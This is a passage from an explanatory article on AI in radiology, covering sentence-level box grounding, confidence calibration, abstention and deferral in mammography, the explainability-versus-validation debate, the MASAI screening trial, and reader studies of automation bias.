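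The result also depends on the images. On one collection, the confidence of CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, fell much more when Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the region a radiologist had marked than when they hid a random region of the same size. On a second collection, hiding the marked region made no clear difference. A model that uses the relevant anatomy in a published test may therefore not do so on a hospital's own X-rays.

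A radiologist can still check most sentences in a draft against the scan, whatever produced them, but single-word errors are easy to miss, and automatic scoring can miss them too. *Fluent but wrong*, a page by the developer Harrison.ai, gives the example of a spine report in which "lytic" (bone destroyed) became "sclerotic" (bone abnormally dense). The other 24 words were identical, and RadFact, a scoring method that uses a language model to compare reports, gave the altered version a perfect 1.00. Harrison.ai sells a competing approach, but the example is a useful warning about published accuracy scores for reports. Checking each sentence also won't reveal a finding the draft leaves out.

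### Tying each sentence to a region

Grounded reporting attaches one or more boxes to each sentence that describes a visible finding. The model can generate these boxes the same way it generates text. *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) introduces RadGrounder, which writes a box's four coordinates as if they were words. In one example, it places a box almost exactly around a nodule in the left lower lung on a CT slice.

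*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) presents MedGrounder, a separate model that matches finished report sentences to boxes on the image. The sentences can come from any report-writing model or from a radiologist. The boxes can help someone check a sentence, but they can't show why another model wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues compared MedGrounder with MAIRA-2 on 2,112 sentences from real reports. MAIRA-2 writes chest X-ray reports and boxes together. A sentence counted as correct only if every box overlapped a radiologist's box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and no box was missing or extra. Some sentences, such as "no pneumothorax", should have no box.

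| Regions the radiologists marked | Sentences | MAIRA-2 correct | MedGrounder correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 874 | 91.0% | 89.7% |
| One | 983 | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| Several | 255 | 14.9% | 24.5% |

MAIRA-2 was correct on 60.7% of all sentences, mostly because it drew no box for sentences that didn't need one. On the 1,238 sentences that needed at least one box, it was correct about 39% of the time. The test is strict, since radiologists themselves differ in how tightly they draw a box. For findings in one place, MAIRA-2 scored 79.5 out of 100 on a looser measure, based only on whether the centre of each box falls inside the marked region. So it usually directs a radiologist to the right area, even when the edges of the box are wrong.

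Accuracy varied greatly between diseases. On a smaller collection of X-rays, MedGrounder correctly placed every box for an enlarged heart, which is also easy to locate with heat maps, but only 16.7% of the boxes for lung opacities.

The sentences in these tests came from human reports, so nearly all of them were presumably true. A radiologist checking an AI draft also needs to know what the model does when a sentence is false. It might leave an invented nodule without a box, which would warn the radiologist, or it might box a blood vessel that looks like a nodule. Neither percentage in the table measures this. Also, 41% of the sentences in the collection have no region to mark, so a radiologist who doubts "no pneumothorax" still has to search the edges of both lungs.

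#### Correct answers with poor boxes

General-purpose models were much worse at locating anatomy. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested them on 418 requests such as "Locate the liver". The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average IoU of 0.24, and fewer than one in five of its boxes reached 0.5. MedGemma scored 0.05, lower than the 0.10 scored by a box fixed in the centre of every image. Most targets were organs, which should be easier to find than small lesions. For small targets, the models tended to draw boxes around a whole organ or a quarter of the image, and some confused left with right on chest X-rays. The paper dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

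GPT-5.5 nevertheless answered 80.1% of the short factual questions in the same collection correctly. Chen and colleagues then cropped the images to the correct region, which should have helped if the models' only problem was finding that region. On the questions where cropping was possible, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 66.8%, and the other three models also did worse, probably because the answers depend partly on the surrounding anatomy. Even a perfectly placed box therefore doesn't show everything such a model used.

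When Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model on answers alone, its accuracy on short questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it stopped producing usable boxes for any of the 418 requests. Mixing in some examples with boxes raised its IoU to 0.36, better than any of the untrained models, and its answers remained almost as good. Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *CURE* that training with more emphasis on the hardest examples improved the boxes in AI-written reports and cut invented findings by 18.6%. Both results suggest that poor grounding is partly due to what developers choose to train for.

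### What a confidence score means

A tool is calibrated if its scores match how often the disease is present. For example, 80% of the scans it scores at 0.8 should show the disease. If a tool that detects clots scores 100 scans at about 0.9 and only 70 of them show a clot, it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points.

Developers can often correct overconfident scores with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score by a constant before converting it to the scale from 0 to 1. They choose the constant using cases with known answers. For example, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2, and dividing that by 2.6 gives 0.85, which converts to 0.70. The corrected scores better match how often the tool is right, but the scans stay in the same order, so the tool gets no better at distinguishing true flags from false ones.

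A confidence score calibrated at one hospital may be wrong at another. Suppose one in five patients has a clot at the first hospital, but only one in 20 does at the second. If nothing else differs, a score of 0.80 at the second hospital means a 46% chance of a clot.

A hospital can check the calibration of confidence scores by grouping a few hundred outputs by score and comparing the scores in each group with the final diagnoses. A radiologist can't check it on a single patient, because a 70% chance is compatible with either result.

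### Leaving uncertain cases to a radiologist

When its confidence falls below a cut-off, software can also give no answer (abstention) or pass the case to a clinician (deferral). Raising the cut-off reduces the software's mistakes but leaves more work for people.

#### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests whether general-purpose models can recognise when to abstain. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version of its test in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. That version had 50 deliberately difficult cases and measured only accuracy. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Two months later, Datta and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its website and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface.

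RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and also collects a confidence rating from 0 to 4, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

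The maximum works out at 10 points per case. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 60% right would score 120 × 10 − 80 × 10 = 400. If it instead answered "I don't know" in 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would score 1,000, slightly more than the radiologists, with no more correct diagnoses than before.

Real models seem to fall short of this. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, but not the highest score. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. A chatbot writes its confidence rating in the same way as the rest of its answer, so a radiologist has no particular reason to treat a rating of 4 as a measured probability.

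The scoring rule may also be too lenient for medicine. A model that answers at full confidence gains points on average if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, but a hospital would want far better odds before relying on a diagnosis without a second look. The CRASH Lab has announced a full paper but has so far published only the results. The cases are also much harder than those in routine practice. The scores are therefore a better guide to how models handle uncertainty than to how often they would be wrong in a clinic.

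#### Uncertainty in breast screening

Mammography offers a more practical example of deferral. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used a model that gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of uncertainty. When the uncertainty is low, the model's output determines whether the woman is recalled for further tests; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports that, in a test on more than 40,000 past examinations, this approach reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the recall or cancer detection rates.

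The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, which the software calculates from the average probability of cancer, *p*:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0.47 when *p* is either 0.1 or 0.9. Its weakness is that a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy. Healthcare in Europe describes a woman whose cancer the model would have missed, but its uncertainty was 0.98, so the examination would have gone to radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old with an early, non-invasive cancer. The model's uncertainty was 0.57, which counted as certain, so it would have cleared her without sending the examination to radiologists. One of the two radiologists who originally read her mammogram had also seen nothing wrong.

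Radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* points out that all the data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Another hospital might need a different cut-off for what counts as certain.

At the RSNA conference in December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented a system that leaves every decision to the radiologist. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how the system places each AI result in a "rule-in", "rule-out" or uncertain zone. The radiologist can treat a positive result in the rule-in zone or a negative one in the rule-out zone as reliable. In the uncertain zone, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

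| | Sensitivity | Negative results that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity is very large, though the summary above Hall's article gives 93% instead of 95%. Specificity, positive predictive value and the overall ability to separate cancers from normal mammograms didn't differ significantly, which is a little odd given that gain. Radiologists may have called more mammograms positive in general, and the study may have been too small to detect the extra false alarms. Hall doesn't give the number of radiologists or cases, and Bahl called for larger studies.

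The test set must also have contained many cancers, because a third of the negative readings without AI were wrong. If specificity was 75%, for example, about half the women had cancer. In a screening programme where one woman in 100 had cancer, the same sensitivities would raise the share of negative readings that were correct only from about 99.5% without AI to 99.9% with it. Radiologists would also see far fewer cancers in the rule-out zone, and would have to notice the rare one that the system had labelled reliably negative.

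## Which AI outputs a clinician can check

Heat maps, boxes, similar cases and written reasons all give a clinician something to inspect besides a score. The usual reason for displaying them is that they help the clinician decide whether to believe the output. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025), for example, suggests that physicians who know which features most influenced a result, and which values would have changed it, can more easily decide whether they agree with the reasoning. The argument has three steps:

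1. An explanation shows the evidence behind the model's output.
2. A clinician can judge that evidence.
3. The clinician can therefore tell right outputs from wrong ones.

For medical images, both premises are doubtful, and the conclusion doesn't follow even when they are true.

### Problems with the usual argument

The first premise requires faithful explanations, but many activation maps reflect the model's workings poorly. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation added to a finished model must be partly wrong, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

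Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) mentions a comparison with the ideal gas law, a simplified formula that helps people understand real gases without describing them exactly. Engineers know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, such as at very high pressure, but radiologists have no similar guide to when a heat map is misleading. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models.

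The second premise fails when the clinician can't tell what the evidence is. If a heat map is bright over the lower left lung, the model may have responded to a hazy patch, a blood vessel or the edge of the heart, and the colours don't show which. Critics call this the interpretability gap. Holm explains that clinicians are likely to fill it by assuming that the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, concede the point for images because a single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas an explanation that singles out a patient's blood glucose refers to something every doctor understands.

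Even if both premises hold, an AI system may be wrong for a credible reason or right for a bad one, as Fok and Weld point out in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). In the earlier collapsed-lung example, the skin fold was a credible reason for a false flag, and the chest drain was a bad reason for a correct one. A clinician who judges each flag by its reason will accept the false flag and reject the correct one.

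### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, software reports that a maze has a way out, and the user can either trust it or solve the maze unaided. If the software also draws the route, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Similar displays can differ greatly in how much they let a person check. If software highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the answer is right, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. A heat map on an X-ray is usually more like the second example, because it marks what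 influenced the answer, and the rest of the image may contradict that answer.

An explanation can help a clinician check a single decision even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. If software draws a route through a maze, the route proves that the maze has a way out, even if the software found its answer by another method. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no radiologist could use it to check for a clot.

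Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI system together outperformed either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It didn't in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

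The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. The five successes involved mazes, quizzes and other questions with definite answers, not medical images. Showing doctors confirmed examples of a diagnosis for comparison is one way to help them verify it. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues tested this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024). Doctors given a wrong AI diagnosis were right 27% of the time, with or without the examples.

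### When checking costs less than reading unaided

A check saves time only if it takes less effort than doing the task without the software. The clinician also has to count the outputs that fail the check, because rejecting an answer often means starting again. Let *r* be the time an unaided reading takes, *c* the time needed to check an output and *q* the share of outputs that the clinician rejects and then has to replace with an unaided reading. Checking saves time if:

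*c* + *q* × *r* < *r*, or *c* < (1 − *q*) × *r*

Suppose the radiologist rejects 59% of flags, as in the earlier example of 1,000 scans, and follows each rejection with an unaided search that takes 60 seconds. If each check takes 10 seconds, the average time per flagged scan is 10 + 0.59 × 60, or about 45 seconds. If each check takes 30 seconds, the average rises to about 65 seconds, and the radiologist would have been quicker ignoring the software. The software saves time only if each check takes less than about 25 seconds.

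This calculation assumes that the radiologist can stop searching once a flag is confirmed. With a triage tool, the radiologist has to review the full images anyway, so checking the flag adds time to every flagged scan. The tool is then worthwhile only if it catches disease that would otherwise be missed or gets urgent scans read sooner. Software-drawn radiotherapy outlines are more likely to save time. In the head and neck example, checking and correcting them took less than half as long as drawing outlines by hand.

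The effort required also affects whether people check at all. Fok and Weld argue that without the route through the maze, a user can only trust the software every time or disregard it every time. Neither approach separates right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that doesn't prove the answer can still help if it makes checking easy enough. In their example, a line covering 90% of the route would leave only a short section for the user to solve.

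### Six outputs and what would settle them

Imaging outputs differ in what would show that they are right or wrong, and in whether that evidence arrives in time.

| Output | What would settle it | Available before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A box around a rib fracture | The image, sometimes with a physical examination | Usually, within minutes |
| A faint brain bleed on which experts disagree | An earlier scan, an MRI scan or a repeat CT | Sometimes, but treatment may be urgent |
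| A lesion that the software marks and the radiologist can't see | Another type of scan, a biopsy or follow-up | Sometimes, at the cost of extra tests |
| A five-year breast cancer risk score | Nothing for one woman; the outcomes of many women test the score in general | No |
| A negative result | A full reading for visible disease, and follow-up for the rest | The reading is, but follow-up isn't |
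| The volume of a lung nodule | A repeat measurement, or a later scan if the question is growth | A repeat measurement is, but a later scan isn't |

Of the six, a box marking a suspected rib fracture is the most like the maze. The radiologist can look there for a crack or a step in the bone's edge, and so checks one rib instead of searching all 24. If the image is unclear, a doctor can press on the spot and ask whether it hurts, which also helps distinguish a new fracture from an old one. Knowing why the network drew the box would add very little.

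With the faint brain bleed, a radiologist can confirm that the CT scan shows a slightly bright patch but not that the patch is blood, because calcium can look similar. If an earlier scan shows the same patch, it probably isn't fresh blood, but many emergency patients have no earlier scan. An explanation of the model can't add information that the image doesn't contain. A doctor considering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke may have to weigh the harm of waiting for another scan against the harm of giving the drug to someone who is bleeding.

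Disagreement among experts also makes it hard to say afterwards whether the clinician or the AI was wrong. If three of five experts say the patch is blood, a reader study that uses the majority label will count a clinician's rejection of the AI's flag as underreliance, even though two of the experts would have rejected it too.

When the software marks a lesion that the radiologist can't see, looking again may not show whether the network has detected a real but subtle pattern or made a mistake. The tool's overall positive predictive value is a poor guide because it includes flags on obvious lesions, which are more likely to be right. The hospital needs a separate record of flags where the radiologist saw nothing. Suppose it followed up 200 patients whose flags radiologists had dismissed for that reason, and four turned out to have cancer. A 2% chance of cancer might justify an ultrasound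 scan but not surgery.

A clinician can check whether a breast cancer risk score applies to a particular woman, for instance whether the developer tested the software on women like her and whether it accounts for an inherited mutation she is known to carry. The clinician can't check the score against her outcome, because a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, and the clinician has to decide on extra screening before the outcome is known.

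Checking a negative result means reading the whole scan, so *c* in the formula is about as large as *r* and checking saves almost nothing. Similarly, one open route proves that the maze has a way out, but proving that it has none requires trying every route.

Another of Fok and Weld's mazes, which has three exits, suggests a partial remedy. The software names the nearest exit. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the route to that exit would help little, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would let the user compare them. A clot detector could similarly display the places that came closest to being flagged. The radiologist could check these quickly, though a clot that the network had scored near zero would still go unnoticed. Fok and Weld haven't tested their prediction about the maze, and it may not carry over to scans.

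For a volume measurement, the radiologist can reject an outline that plainly includes a blood vessel but can't see an error smaller than a pixel. Such an error matters only if it would change the decision. Suppose a hospital orders an extra scan for nodules above 250 mm³, and the software reports a diameter of 8 mm, which gives a volume of 268 mm³. If the diameter could be off by 0.5 mm either way, the true volume lies between about 221 and 322 mm³, and the radiologist can't tell from the outline whether it is above the limit. For a nodule measured at 900 mm³, the same error in diameter wouldn't change the decision.

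### Explanation or validation

When clinicians can't check an output, they can still consider how often the software is right compared with how often they are. Fok and Weld call reliance "strategy-graded" when researchers judge it by whether the person or the tool was more likely to be right, and "outcome-graded" when they judge it by whether the particular answer was right. Overreliance in the earlier table is outcome-graded. If a person is right 60% of the time and a tool 99.999% of the time, following the tool is a sensible strategy even when it is wrong.

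That comparison requires good evidence about the tool's accuracy, and some researchers think such evidence is a better basis for using AI than an explanation. Holm contrasts two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output. On the Explanation View, the clinician needs an explanation of why the model produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the kind of testing that medicine requires of drugs and devices.

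Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam defended the Validation View in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Holm reports that they think explanations can help people develop reliable systems but shouldn't be used to justify individual outputs. They think hospitals should instead rely on rigorous tests in many different populations, including tests of whether patients do better. According to Cinà and colleagues, their reason is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they fall back on intuition.

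Ghassemi had made a similar case in a 2020 talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when it displayed its formula than when it gave no explanation. She wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from different patients, and auditors to use explanations to look for bias.

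Supporters of the Validation View also compare AI with medicines, an argument that Holm traces in the notes to Ghassemi and colleagues and to the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Supporters argue that good trials should be able to justify an opaque model, just as they can justify a drug that nobody can explain. On this view, choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

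Cinà and colleagues object that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine because they need to know how it can fail. This is a fair objection to treating every tool like a pill, but it mainly supports teaching clinicians about a tool's weaknesses, which Ghassemi also wants. It doesn't show that clinicians need an explanation with each output.

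Holm objects that doctors have to make many decisions together with patients. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives, so she can't weigh the reasons against what matters to her. This is a persuasive case for explaining treatment recommendations, but it is weaker when a radiologist is deciding whether a scan shows a clot, because the answer doesn't depend on the patient's values. Holm concedes that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough.

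The other defences are more practical. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between explanation and validation, and that explanations may help them discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. They accept that clinicians may read their own beliefs into an explanation, but think the solution is training. They compare explanations to p-values, which statisticians still use even though many researchers misuse them. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists using AI to find lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they were also shown heat maps. They also recommend combining explanations with information about the system's design, training data and reliability.

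The main question for clinicians is whether explanations reduce their errors, which has to be tested in experiments. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that few prospective studies have done this. The answer matters more for some tools than for others. Blackman (2025) reviews the published arguments and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

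### Outcome evidence from the MASAI trial

Breast screening provides an unusually good example of the evidence that the Validation View calls for. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them.

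Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Counting these cancers helps check negative results, because follow-up reveals many of the cancers that screening missed.

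| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and the result met that criterion. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

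The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The sensitivities and interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found more than two years later, and others might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up can't show how many belong to each group.

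These results give a health service good reason to consider this way of screening, but a radiologist can't use them to decide whether to accept a particular mark. With about 53,000 women in the AI group and a specificity of 98.5%, radiologists must have recalled nearly 800 women who didn't have cancer, so only about 30% of recalled women had it. If the software marks what looks to the radiologist like normal overlapping tissue, the radiologist can't tell from the trial average whether that mark is false.

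The MASAI trial also tested the software together with radiologists who could reject its marks, so the specificity it measured depends partly on how often they correctly did so. Radiologists who accepted every mark could recall many more healthy women than those in the trial, even with identical software.

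## How often clinicians accept wrong outputs, and how the reading procedure changes it

A wrong output can lead a radiologist into a mistake they wouldn't have made alone. Alberdi and colleagues found an early example in 2004, when they tested computer-aided detection, older software that marked mammograms. One group of readers saw the marks and another didn't. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the cancers the software had missed, readers without it recognised 46% and readers with it recognised only 21%.

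The two groups contained different people, which may explain part of the gap. Still, some readers seem to have taken the missing marks to mean that there was nothing to find. Newer experiments with AI have mostly shown the same effect.

### Ten right suggestions before the first wrong one

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. On this scale, 2 means a harmless finding and 4 means one suspicious enough for a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

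The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from an RSNA press release on the study, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
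| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. With wrong ones, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, were correct about twice as often as the others but still wrong more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

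The early run of correct suggestions probably made the radiologists trust the system too much. Suppose a radiologist begins with no idea of its accuracy, so that any value from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After *n* correct suggestions in a row, the radiologist should expect the next one to be right with probability:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 10 correct suggestions, this estimate is 11/12, or 92%, but only 28 of the next 40 suggestions (70%) were right. A system with a steady accuracy of 70% would get its first 10 suggestions right only about 3% of the time. Some of the overreliance may therefore have been a reasonable response to misleading evidence. Something similar could happen if a tool works well for months and then becomes less accurate after a hospital installs a new scanner.

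We can't tell from these figures how often radiologists would be wrong in practice, because that also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 60 percentage points more often when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong. If all of that difference came from the suggestions, a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would cause about 18 wrong readings in every 100, and one that was wrong in 5% would cause about 3. The effect of each error could be larger when errors are rare, because readers would have less reason to expect them.

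The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged unaided. A wrong category doesn't always affect the patient, because category 1 (nothing found) and category 2 (a harmless finding) normally both lead back to routine screening.

Other experiments have found different rates. In a study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

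### Keeping the AI result on file and drawing a box

Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists read the full set four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then three times with it. In the AI sessions, they saw "normal" or "abnormal" on each X-ray and heard the experimenter read the result aloud.

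The researchers had invented the AI results. They made 78 correct and 12 wrong, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal. In one session, they told the radiologists that the hospital wouldn't keep the results. In the other two, they said the results would stay on file, and in one of these, a box also marked the suspicious area on each "abnormal" X-ray. The analysis leaves out one radiologist, who had guessed that the study might be about his or her own behaviour.

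| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly reported "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI wrongly reported "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made more mistakes in all three AI sessions, although the increase in false alarms with a box was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). When the AI was right, they did better with it than without it.

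Deleting the AI's result slightly reduced unnecessary CT scans, by 5.5 percentage points, or about two of the 40 readings behind that figure. It also seemed to reduce missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict the AI when there is a record of the disagreement. That fits the legal incentives described earlier, and the effect may be stronger in practice, because these radiologists knew that no patient would sue them.

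The boxes significantly reduced missed cancers but not unnecessary scans, although the paper's summary claims both. The drop in missed cancers is a little puzzling, because the AI drew no box on the cancers it labelled normal. The researchers suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times, so practice may have helped. The result is also based on only four cancers and five radiologists.

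### Missed cancers mislead readers more consistently than false flags

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial tool's real mistakes, unlike the two experiments above, which used fake AI results. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers chose the mammograms to include 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy women's scans that it had wrongly marked.

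The table compares the results with those of the earlier studies. For Bernstein and colleagues, it uses the session in which the AI result stayed on file and there was no box.

| Software's mistake | What the study measured | Study | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Cancers that readers caught | Alberdi | 46% | 21% |
| | | Bernstein | 97% | 67% |
| | | Taib | 71% | 39% |
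| False flag | Healthy patients whom readers flagged | Bernstein | 51% | 86% |
| | | Taib | 79% | 61% |

In all three studies, when readers had the software, they caught 25 to 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers it missed. The studies differed so much in their images, software and readers that the similar size of the drop may be a coincidence.

The results for false flags point in opposite directions, possibly because the readers saw different information. The chest X-ray radiologists saw only the word "abnormal", while Taib and colleagues' tool gave each marked region a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and displayed marks that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram with two marks that scored 35 and one that scored 10. Six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only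 two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the marks counted as false flags in the analysis.

The readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) when the tool had missed a cancer, down from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. That 6% fall seems too small to explain why they caught so many fewer cancers. Some readers may have looked at the lesion and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it, but the fixation rate can't show where they looked.

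The researchers recommend that developers prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to do this, but it adds marks that take time to check. The typical reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more, so the researchers also warn against increasing the number of marks.

### How the share of cancers affects readers

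Reader studies contain an unusually high share of cancers, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined how this affects readers. They used 758 mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists divided the work so that two read each mammogram, and they discussed any that either had flagged. They did this without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool.

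| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening at the hospital | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Even without AI, the study radiologists flagged far more women than the hospital's original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that the set contained many cancers and became quicker to suspect one. That is plausible, but only the original readers knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the high proportion of cancers. If the explanation is right, a hospital that uses AI to sort high-risk scans into a separate list could change its radiologists' behaviour in the same way.

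The AI result moved the radiologists towards the tool's own balance of sensitivity and specificity. The researchers had set that balance using a threshold from an earlier study that matched radiologists in ordinary screening, rather than the developers' default. With AI, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women but found 23 fewer cancers. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

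Radiologists changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to normal and six from normal to suspicious. In 111 of the 168 (66%), the suspicion was false, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. Almost all of the 168 changes involved mammograms in BI-RADS category 3, where the radiologist was already unsure, so the AI had little influence on findings that looked clearly malignant.

### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

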